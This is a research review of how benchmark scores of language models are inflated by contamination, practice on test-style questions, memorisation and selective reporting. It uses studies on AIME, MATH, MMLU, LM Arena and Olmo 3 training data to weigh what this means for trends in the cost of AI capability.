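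Wu and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment and saw the same gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

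They attribute the gains on MATH-500 to the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can move a token's probability, here 20% either way. With random rewards, the algorithm on average pushes a probability back whenever it crosses a limit. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed back from either side. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the algorithm only ever pushes it up. Training therefore strengthens outputs that already had a high probability, including memorised answers.

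Much of the apparent gain came from the format of the questions. The experimenters had used a chat format that the base model had never learned, which lowered its starting score. Some of what the model then learned in training was how to handle that format.

Qwen2.5 may be good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training. Wu and colleagues think their results rule out this alternative explanation, but the evidence is not strong enough. Their long sums with decimal answers differ from competition problems in many ways besides being new, and they needed a different reward formula. New competition problems would have been a better control. But the practical advice, to test training methods on new problems and on several model families, holds under either explanation.

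### Distilled models on the 2025 AIME

AIME, an American school competition, has 30 problems a year with whole-number answers. The 2025 contest took place in February, a few weeks after DeepSeek released the small models distilled from R1, so they can't have trained on its problems. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran these and many other small models ten times each on the 2024 and 2025 contests. On the 2024 contest, the two smallest distilled models scored 28.7% and 52.3%, close to the 28.9% and 55.5% that DeepSeek had reported, so lucky runs do not explain DeepSeek's figures.

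On the 2025 contest, the two distilled models scored 22.3 and 39.0, drops of 6.4 and 13.3 points. Comparing each model with the one it started from can show how much of the drop came from distillation. Both were tested on the same problems, so a harder contest in 2025 would have been harder for both.

| Model | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Gain, 2024 | Gain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
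| R1's 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | distillation | 28.7 | 22.3 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| R1's 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | distillation | 52.3 | 39.0 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | distillation | 30.5 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | distillation | 53.0 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 33.7 |
| LIMR 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 | 10.0 | −0.9 |
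| Oat-Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | reinforcement learning | 19.7 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | R1's 1.5B student | reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| STILL-3 1.5B | R1's 1.5B student | reinforcement learning | 34.7 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

About 95% of the gain from distilling R1 carried over to the new contest. LIMR and Oat-Zero, which also started from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, showed none of their gains there, plausibly because reinforcement learning had made the model better at recalling the 2024 problems it had already memorised. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit and that training on a larger model's written reasoning generalises better. Open Reasoner Zero and DeepScaleR are exceptions, which they single out as successes.

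This comparison shows that distillation did not add inflation, but the student's score may still be inflated, because subtracting the starting model's score also subtracts any inflation the student inherited from it. The starting model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, dropped 12 points between the two contests, from 20.7 to 8.7. Still, the student scored 39 on problems it cannot have seen, so it has learned a great deal of competition mathematics. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 22.3 on the 2025 contest, more than twice GPT-4o's score on the 2024 contest.

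A new AIME also can't show whether a model does well only on AIME-style problems. OpenThinker2 scored 15 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2025, but lower on three other mathematics tests, including a drop from 55.6 to 46.9 on OlympiadBench. Its developers had not reported results on those three tests, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers chose training data that suited the benchmarks they did report.

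### Noise on a test of 30 problems

With so few problems, chance has a large effect. If a model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, the standard error of its score on 30 of them is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. For the difference between two such tests it is about 13 points. Running the model ten times reduces only part of this error. It averages out the model's luck in answering, but not the luck in which problems the contest happened to contain.

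The results for R1's 7-billion-parameter student make it possible to separate run-to-run variation from the effect of the choice of problems. At its score of 52.3, a single run has a standard error of 9.1 points, or a variance of 83. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.3, which accounts for about 40 of that variance, and the choice of problems accounts for the remaining 43. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run variance to 4, for a total of 47 and a standard error of about 7 points. The same calculation for 2025 gives a similar figure, so the drop of 13.3 points has a standard error of about 10. This drop could be due to chance or to a harder contest, and the smaller student's drop of 6.4 points is even less conclusive.

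Noise of this size also undermined many claims of progress. Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks for three models that started from R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models repeatedly and found no significant improvement. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points.

### Adjusting for difficulty in MathArena

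*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics contests, usually within days of each one. It uses the human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty between years. If the contestant who beat 90% of the others scored 60% in one year and 50% in the next, a model that scored 60% in the first year should score about 50% in the second.

After this adjustment, many models scored 10 to 20 points too high on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points too high, which is more than chance can plausibly explain. The gap between the 2024 and 2025 results was much smaller for HMMT, a harder and less famous contest. Developers have less reason to collect HMMT problems or tune their models to them, so the smaller gap supports the view that AIME 2024 scores were inflated.

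The size of the inflation is less certain. Every model was tested on the same 60 AIME problems, so testing more models does not remove the effect of chance in which problems appeared. People and models may also find different problems hard. Balunovic and colleagues found that 8 of the 2025 AIME problems had already appeared online in similar form. Most of these were easy, but if their earlier appearance raised scores at all, the comparison understates the inflation. For many models, 10 to 20 points is a reasonable but rough estimate, and some of the inflation may come from tuning rather than leaked questions.

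This does not show that small models' scores were inflated more. Balunovic and colleagues conclude that AIME 2024 contamination affected most leading models, not just the small ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues did not test R1, so their results cannot show whether the scores of models distilled from R1 fell further than R1's own. Of the studies described here, only GSM1k directly compares many small and large models, and it found a difference of a few points.

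### Cheap and expensive models on less famous contests

If developers tuned their small models mainly to AIME, those models should fall further behind on less famous contests. MathArena's results on four contests from 2025 include several pairs of models from the same developer. For each pair, the table shows the smaller or cheaper model's score minus the other's.

| Pair | AIME | HMMT | BRUMO | CMIMC |
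|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B and 120B | −0.8 | −15.0 | −6.7 | −13.1 |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | −10.0 | −14.1 | −10.9 | −16.2 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | −7.5 | +0.9 | −1.7 | −6.9 |
| GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.5 | −10.0 | −8.3 | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.5 |

Only the first pair clearly fits that prediction. The 20-billion-parameter model does about as well on AIME as one six times its size, but trails it by 15 points on HMMT. Tuning could explain this, but so could the fact that both models solve about 90% of the AIME problems, which leaves the larger one little room to score higher. The GLM models show the opposite pattern. All of these models were released after the contests, so none of the scores comes from a truly fresh test.

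The Grok models are good evidence that a fall in price can be real. Grok 4 Fast cost an average of $0.18 to run on a contest, compared with $7.56 for Grok 4, and the two did about equally well on all four contests. They also tied at 47.5% on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. Grok 4 Fast cost $2.22 to run on those problems, and Grok 4 cost $46.92, or 21 times as much. With only 20 problems, each score is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

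It is unclear whether inflation is growing as models improve. With GSM1k's standard prompt, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2 dropped by 5 to 6 points, and the four versions of the newer Phi-3 dropped by 1 to 4. The larger drops on AIME come from a harder, smaller test, so they do not show that inflation grew between 2024 and 2025. Future contests may not settle the question. Balunovic and colleagues expected models to solve nearly every problem in contests of this kind as early as 2026. Once a model solves almost everything in both the old and new contests, its score no longer drops, even if its developer tuned it to the old one.

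## Practice on the kind of question a benchmark asks

A new contest cannot show how much of a model's score comes from practising that kind of problem. To measure this, researchers can give every model the same practice and then retest them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) did this with 56 models. Newer models had scored well ahead of older ones trained with the same compute, but the lead disappeared after equal practice.

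A model can be trained on the test task without seeing any question from the benchmark, so the practice is not contamination. The researchers do not regard it as misconduct. A model that has only learned to continue web text is bad at answering questions, so developers have good reason to train it on questions and answers. By early 2024, several developers were openly describing such choices. Alibaba included instruction data in Qwen's pre-training, Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training data to look more like question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

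Practice distorts a comparison only when the models have had different amounts of it. If two models have equal knowledge but only one has been trained on multiple-choice questions, that one scores higher and looks more efficient on a plot of score against training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose letting every model train for the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

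### Equal practice for 56 models

The 56 models were base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c₀) + θ · N + r

where C is the compute used in pre-training, c₀ is the point on the log scale below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, and 19.1 on GSM8K, the school word problems.

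They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing it on GSM8K. This reduced the gap to about half a point on both. Older models gained far more from the training than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it. The newer models' small gains suggest that they had already been trained on similar questions.

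To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, so that any advantage over the originals could only have come from practice. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly wider margins than the newer models had. When both groups received further training, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each test. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 did not change the main result much.

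### The same questions as multiple choice

Newer models might also have done better because the benchmarks' questions had leaked into their training data. To test this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge, which has school science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Usually, the prompt for these benchmarks leaves out the answer options, and the software checks which of four answers the model rates most likely to come next. MMLU instead lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model chooses a letter. The researchers ran ARC and HellaSwag in both formats.

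| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, usual format | 0.1 points | |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps of 1.4 points or less are not statistically significant. Newer models were clearly ahead only when the questions looked like MMLU's. If they had memorised the questions and answers, they should have been ahead in the usual format too. In the reverse experiment, which ran MMLU in ARC's format, the newer models' lead of about 7 points almost disappeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily know more.

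The practice questions are also unlikely to have taught the older models much of what MMLU tests. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the questions are largely reading-comprehension exercises.

The case is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as the format. Newer models may have learned this mathematics from better pre-training data, in which case part of their lead was real skill that older models could also acquire with little extra training. The estimate is also less precise. In a fuller statistical model, the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K is estimated at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with a true advantage of up to about 6 points, a third of the original lead. On MMLU, the corresponding limit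 is about 1.4 points.

### What equal practice does to a cost trend

The newer models came out, on average, about eleven months after the older ones, so their leads on MMLU and GSM8K are close to yearly rates. In the earlier worked example, ten times the compute raised the score by 20 points. At that rate, a lead of 7.3 points looks like a 2.3-fold fall in the compute needed, and a lead of 19.1 points looks like a ninefold fall. The true rate for these benchmarks may differ, but differences in how much practice the models had could clearly account for a good part of a measured yearly fall.

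Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also drew the Pareto frontier of score against training compute with and without the newer models. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the area between the two curves shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. By this measure, practice accounted for more than four-fifths of the apparent progress.

Older models could have had this practice with very little extra compute. Going through the mathematics problems three times means training on about 600 million tokens, which would have added about 0.03% to the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Anyone who starts a trend line from Llama 2's original score is therefore attributing to later models a saving that Llama 2's users could largely have had already.

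This correction applies to training compute, but not necessarily to the price of using a model. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B and took nearly as much compute to train, but it is much cheaper to run because it has about a ninth of the parameters.

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how much compute a developer can save by preparing for particular benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected web pages that resembled the practice questions of ten common benchmarks. To reach the same average score on those benchmarks, models trained on data from the best existing filters needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute as models trained on the selected pages. If the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, the saving equals six to eleven months of progress. Leaked questions do not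 explain the saving, because filtering out text that overlapped with the tests made almost no difference.

The researchers also tested some of the models on 39 other benchmarks. The table shows average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, all trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the web pages were chosen | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
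| similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| by an existing general filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Preparing for the ten benchmarks raised the average score on them by 1.7 points and lowered it on the others by 2.1. A cost trend based on the ten would therefore show progress, while one based on the 39 would show performance getting worse. Smaller training runs also did best with a narrower selection of pages. The best share to keep was about 3% for a run of 10²⁰ operations and, by the researchers' estimate, 30% for one of 10²³. If narrow selection helps small models most, their developers have more reason to prepare for benchmarks, which would inflate the scores of cheap models more.

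### Whether practice counts as progress

Most buyers use a model as it comes. If a company needs short mathematics problems solved, a model that has practised them is worth more to the company than one that could have learned to solve them. Buyers of a closed model may not be able to fine-tune it. For such buyers, the fall in price is real even if all of it comes from practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), two of whom also worked on the 56-model study, accept part of this argument. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, they say that ordinary testing remains useful for judging how well a model works as delivered, while equal fine-tuning measures what they call its potential.

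How much a buyer gains depends on how closely their work resembles the test. Few people need a model to answer multiple-choice questions, but many need one to work through calculations. The same paper compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which gives some idea of how far an advantage on one test carries over to others. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. This rose to about 88% when every model was first trained for each benchmark. Much of the original disagreement therefore seems to come from unequal practice, although fine-tuning may also have erased some real differences in what the models were good at.

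Preparing for many kinds of test at once comes closer to general improvement. In the Apple experiment, the models prepared for the 39 benchmarks had not been prepared for the ten common ones, but still did slightly better on them than models trained with the general filter. The gain was only 0.2 points in the table, but 0.7 when the researchers used another collection of web pages.

A buyer's price index should therefore count practice as a gain, at least for work that resembles the test. A forecast of algorithmic progress should count it at most once, because further practice eventually adds little. Someone who wants to know when a dangerous capability became cheap should compare models after equal practice. Anyone with an older open-weight model could have fine-tuned it for the task, so the capability may have been cheap earlier than the trend suggests. If so, its cost has fallen more slowly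 since then.

### Harder tests, reasoning models and agents

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 chat models. The newer models' lead shrank from 6.3 points to 0.1 on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. They also tested the base models on five harder benchmarks, with the same practice data.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 points | 0.2 |
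| MuSR (reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH remained statistically significant. MMLU-Pro has ten answer options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, equal fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. Practice questions closer to MMLU-Pro's format might have closed more of the gap, but some real progress may remain. This matters for the estimate by Mertens and colleagues, who used only MMLU-Pro. The GPQA result is less informative about price trends based on GPQA Diamond, because these base models scored little better than chance and the trends follow models that score far higher.

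Equal fine-tuning works less well for reasoning models. Wang and Heckel found that one small model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which set of 1,000 worked examples they trained it on, so they used reinforcement learning instead. The model first trains on one problem with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. For each of these questions, it gives several answers, and training rewards the most common one.

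They applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math 7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. In published results, those versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek's distilled student of R1, however, kept its lead. This agrees with the AIME results, where almost all of its gain carried over to the new contest. It is good evidence that distillation can teach more than familiarity with a test.

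The result for the other versions is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Math had memorised much of MATH-500, and rewarding its most common answers may have strengthened its memory of the right ones. Wang and Heckel found that a model trained on half of the questions did about as well on the other half. But this does not rule out memorisation, because both halves were probably in the model's earlier training data.

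The available evidence on agents comes from changing familiar tasks. MaxxBench, a test by Lo and Lo, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by asking for lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have caused some of this drop by making the tasks harder. Leaked test content could also contribute, since on 9 of 63 tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in another benchmark's hidden tests. A closer parallel to the 56-model study would give older agents the same practice as newer ones and see whether they catch up. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study by Shibaev and colleagues in which gains from optimising for one coding benchmark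 carried over to other tests only to a limited extent.

### Choosing the version with the best leaderboard score

The LM Arena leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model there and publish only the best score. It counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

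To see what this could gain, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise. With that margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high on average. This excess should shrink if the released version continues to collect votes, whereas an advantage from suiting the voters' tastes would last. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce. The paper's simulation is less useful because its reported gains seem inconsistent, at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

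Practice helps on the Arena too. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on different mixtures of data with the same training budget. Raising the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues accept that there are valid reasons for private testing, but want the Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once. In December 2024, the Arena's operators published a policy committing them to show models to users at a consistent rate, but the researchers found that the rates still differed widely. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received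 30%.

This could also explain why Epoch AI found that small open models lag further behind on the Arena than on benchmarks. The largest companies may have had more practice on the Arena, which would raise their models' scores there and make small open models look further behind than they are.

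## Test questions and their paraphrases in training data

Developers train models on so much text that they cannot easily keep every test question out of it. Leaked questions may raise a score a lot or hardly at all, depending on how often they appear, how closely the training text matches them and what the model could already do. Outsiders rarely know what a finished model's training data contained, so researchers measure the effect by training models on known amounts of test material and comparing them with models trained on data without any.

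### Copies of the MATH test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed up to 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions, into the web text. Each copy replaced an equal amount of web text, so adding copies did not lengthen training.

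With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. A hundred copies come to 140 million tokens, which is 2% of the largest model's training data and a fifth of the smallest model's.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere. When the researchers changed only the wording of the problems, or only the numbers, scores fell to almost zero, even for models trained on 316 copies.

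The loss on the reference solutions is a more sensitive measure than the score. It falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the text of those solutions. For each number of copies, the researchers fitted the curve

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and E is the level that the loss approaches as compute grows without limit. For clean data, E was 3.59. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than that, even with a single copy. On this curve, one copy of the test is worth more than an unlimited amount of clean training. However, the curve extrapolates from five very small models, and the lower loss brought hardly any more correct answers until the models had seen many more copies.

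Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies of the test questions. If every developer's training data includes the same web pages with leaked questions, those pages could therefore inflate the scores of expensive models more than those of cheap ones. Benchmarks would then understate the fall in the cost of AI capability.

Further training on fresh text weakens the effect of leaked test questions. It lowered the test loss of clean models but raised that of heavily contaminated ones. Small commercial models train on a very large amount of text for their size. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times as many as in the main experiment, so a few copies of a test in its web data would probably have little effect. GSM1k nevertheless showed more inflation in small models than in others. This may come from test questions in later training,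 which uses far less data, or from training on similar problems.

Later training can also erase what a model has memorised. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, test loss fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and rose for those that had seen more. On problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases, so the contaminated models were getting better at mathematics while forgetting the test.

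### Temperature and the length of a solution

At a sampling temperature of 0, a language model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. Suppose a model has memorised a solution so well that the right token has a probability of 99% at every step. It recites the solution perfectly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it makes a mistake about once every 100 tokens, and one wrong token can be enough to stop it from recalling the rest. A model that can solve the problem can word the solution in many ways, so an unusual token does less harm.

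In the experiment, scores barely changed up to a temperature of 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at the t-th token of a solution as E + A · t^(−α), with E, A and α fitted separately from those above. The chance that the model recites the whole solution is e raised to minus the sum of these losses. That chance depends on how quickly the loss falls from token to token, as these invented values show.

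| Loss at token t | Chance of reciting 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| constant at 0.01 | 37% | 2% |
| 0.1 · t^(−0.5) | 16% | 2% |
| 0.1 · t^(−2) | 85% | 85% |

In the last row, the losses shrink so fast that their sum levels off, and the model can recite a solution of any length. This happens when E is close to zero and α is above 1, which requires many copies. A higher temperature roughly divides α by the temperature, so it can bring α below 1 and take the model out of this state.

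Reasoning models generate thousands of tokens per problem, so reciting memorized text word for word is unlikely to explain their scores. They may still have memorized short final answers, such as those on AIME.

### Tiny models with record scores

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, tested how high a model can score through memorisation alone. They trained old models with 23 to 220 million parameters on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a suite of ten tests, leaving out one test each time. The table compares the scores of their smallest model, a two-layer version of BART, with the best scores on the HELM-lite leaderboard in May 2025.

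| Test | Best on the leaderboard | BART, 23 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 98.6 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 86.3 (GPT-4o) | 92.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.9 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 82.8 |
| MATH | 92.0 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 84.3 |
| OpenBookQA (left out of training) | 97.2 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.0 |

The tiny model beat the leaderboard's best on eight of the nine tests it had trained on, and a version with 139 million parameters did so on all nine. The smallest model needed up to 100 passes through the test sets, which is about the number of copies at which scores jumped in the MATH experiment.

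In a cost trend based on GSM8K, this BART would count as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But developers are unlikely to release such a model, because a single new test would show that its score is inflated. The models distilled from R1 are clearly very different, since they kept about 95% of their gain on a new AIME.

### Equivalent questions in the training data of Olmo 3

Developers can filter out exact copies of test questions fairly easily. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model what it needs to solve it. For example, one question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data contains another function that does the same job with different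 names and a different method.

Researchers searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. Software converted each training text and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists. For each question, the researchers took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate of the question. A stronger language model then checked the matches that the first had accepted.

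| Benchmark | Content | Questions with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | basic Python exercises | 100% |
| CodeForces | competitive programming | 76% |
| ZebraLogic | logic-grid puzzles | at least 49.5%, as exact copies |
| MuSR | murder mysteries | none found |

Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. But that judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. With 100 candidates per question, a 1.4% error rate would produce at least one false duplicate for 76% of questions. The second check should remove many of these errors. Looking only at the closest match is more reliable because it allows only one chance of error per question. That match was a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces questions and about 90% of MBPP questions.

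The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team has since fixed the error. Olmo 3's score on the benchmark rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The leak probably contributed, but reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning in general.

Standard filters miss semantic duplicates because they compare strings of text. GPT-3's developers searched for 13 matching words in a row, and GPT-4's developers searched for 50 matching characters. Two programs that flatten a list may share only a few common keywords, as unrelated programs do, so a filter loose enough to catch them would also remove a lot of harmless code. Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven published or standard methods to the duplicates they had found. The best method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and the five methods they ran on CodeForces removed 10.9% together.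 All seven methods together removed 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

A developer probably should not remove all such duplicates. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a model never trained on it would be worse at programming.

### The effect on seen and unseen questions

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. For MuSR, they made semantic duplicates by writing a new story around the same or nearly the same chain of clues. They also tested the model on a related benchmark.

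| Benchmark and training data | Score before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
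| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Olmo 3 improved by more than 20 points on MuSR questions it had never seen, as much as on those it had seen, so it cannot have done this by recalling answers. It learned how to solve MuSR mysteries, much as it would have by training on the test task. Paraphrases did not improve the scores of the tiny models in the MATH experiment, probably because those models could hardly do mathematics. Most models used to measure cost trends are closer to Olmo 3 in size and ability, so its results are a better guide to the effect of paraphrases in practice.

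As a control, the researchers trained the model on the most similar texts that were not duplicates, and its MuSR score barely changed. But the training data contained no puzzles like MuSR's, so this shows only that loosely related text does not help. Training on new murder mysteries with unrelated plots would show whether duplicates of the test questions raise the score more than practice on the same kind of puzzle does.

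Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that the gains are shallow is thin, because Olmo 3 scores near chance on the benchmark paired with MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consists of school science questions. The most similar pair in the study is MBPP and HumanEval, which both consist of short Python problems. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP questions raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, which looks like an ordinary gain in programming skill. Training on exact copies of MBPP questions mainly helped with the copied questions.

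The researchers also tried to estimate the effect of semantic duplicates at a realistic rate. They estimated that duplicates of any one MBPP question make up about 4 in 10,000 training examples in the Olmo data. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four semantic duplicates of each of 125 questions into a set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this set scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen MuSR questions than models trained on clean data. Olmo 3 and two Qwen models all showed this gap, though part of Olmo's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

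Murder mysteries in the style of one benchmark make up 5% of the experiment's training data, which is less natural than it sounds because the search found no such puzzles in the real data. A rate of 4 in 10,000 is plausible for elementary Python exercises because so many people write them. The 10 to 11 points are a fair estimate of what a developer could gain by devoting 5% of the fine-tuning data to one benchmark, but not of how much accidental contamination raises scores on an average benchmark.

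### From teacher to student

In these experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning and answers that Olmo 3 trained on, so the experiments were distillation with test questions as prompts. Zhang and colleagues point out the risk that benchmark questions end up among the prompts by accident. If that happens and the developer keeps only solutions that match the answer key, the student model trains on correct answers to the test.

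Wang and colleagues, who found a gain of about 9 points from contaminated distillation, also measured what such data can save. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Average over six benchmarks | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5 | 21.7 |
| 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the six benchmarks (13,735 in all) | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2 | 60.0 |

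Training on the largest clean set, which had 1.2 million examples, raised scores more overall, but the contaminated set gave more than half that improvement with about a ninetieth as many examples. The contaminated set also led to higher scores than the clean set on GPQA Diamond and one mathematics test. Nobody has shown that a widely used distilled model got a large part of its score from training on test questions or their paraphrases.

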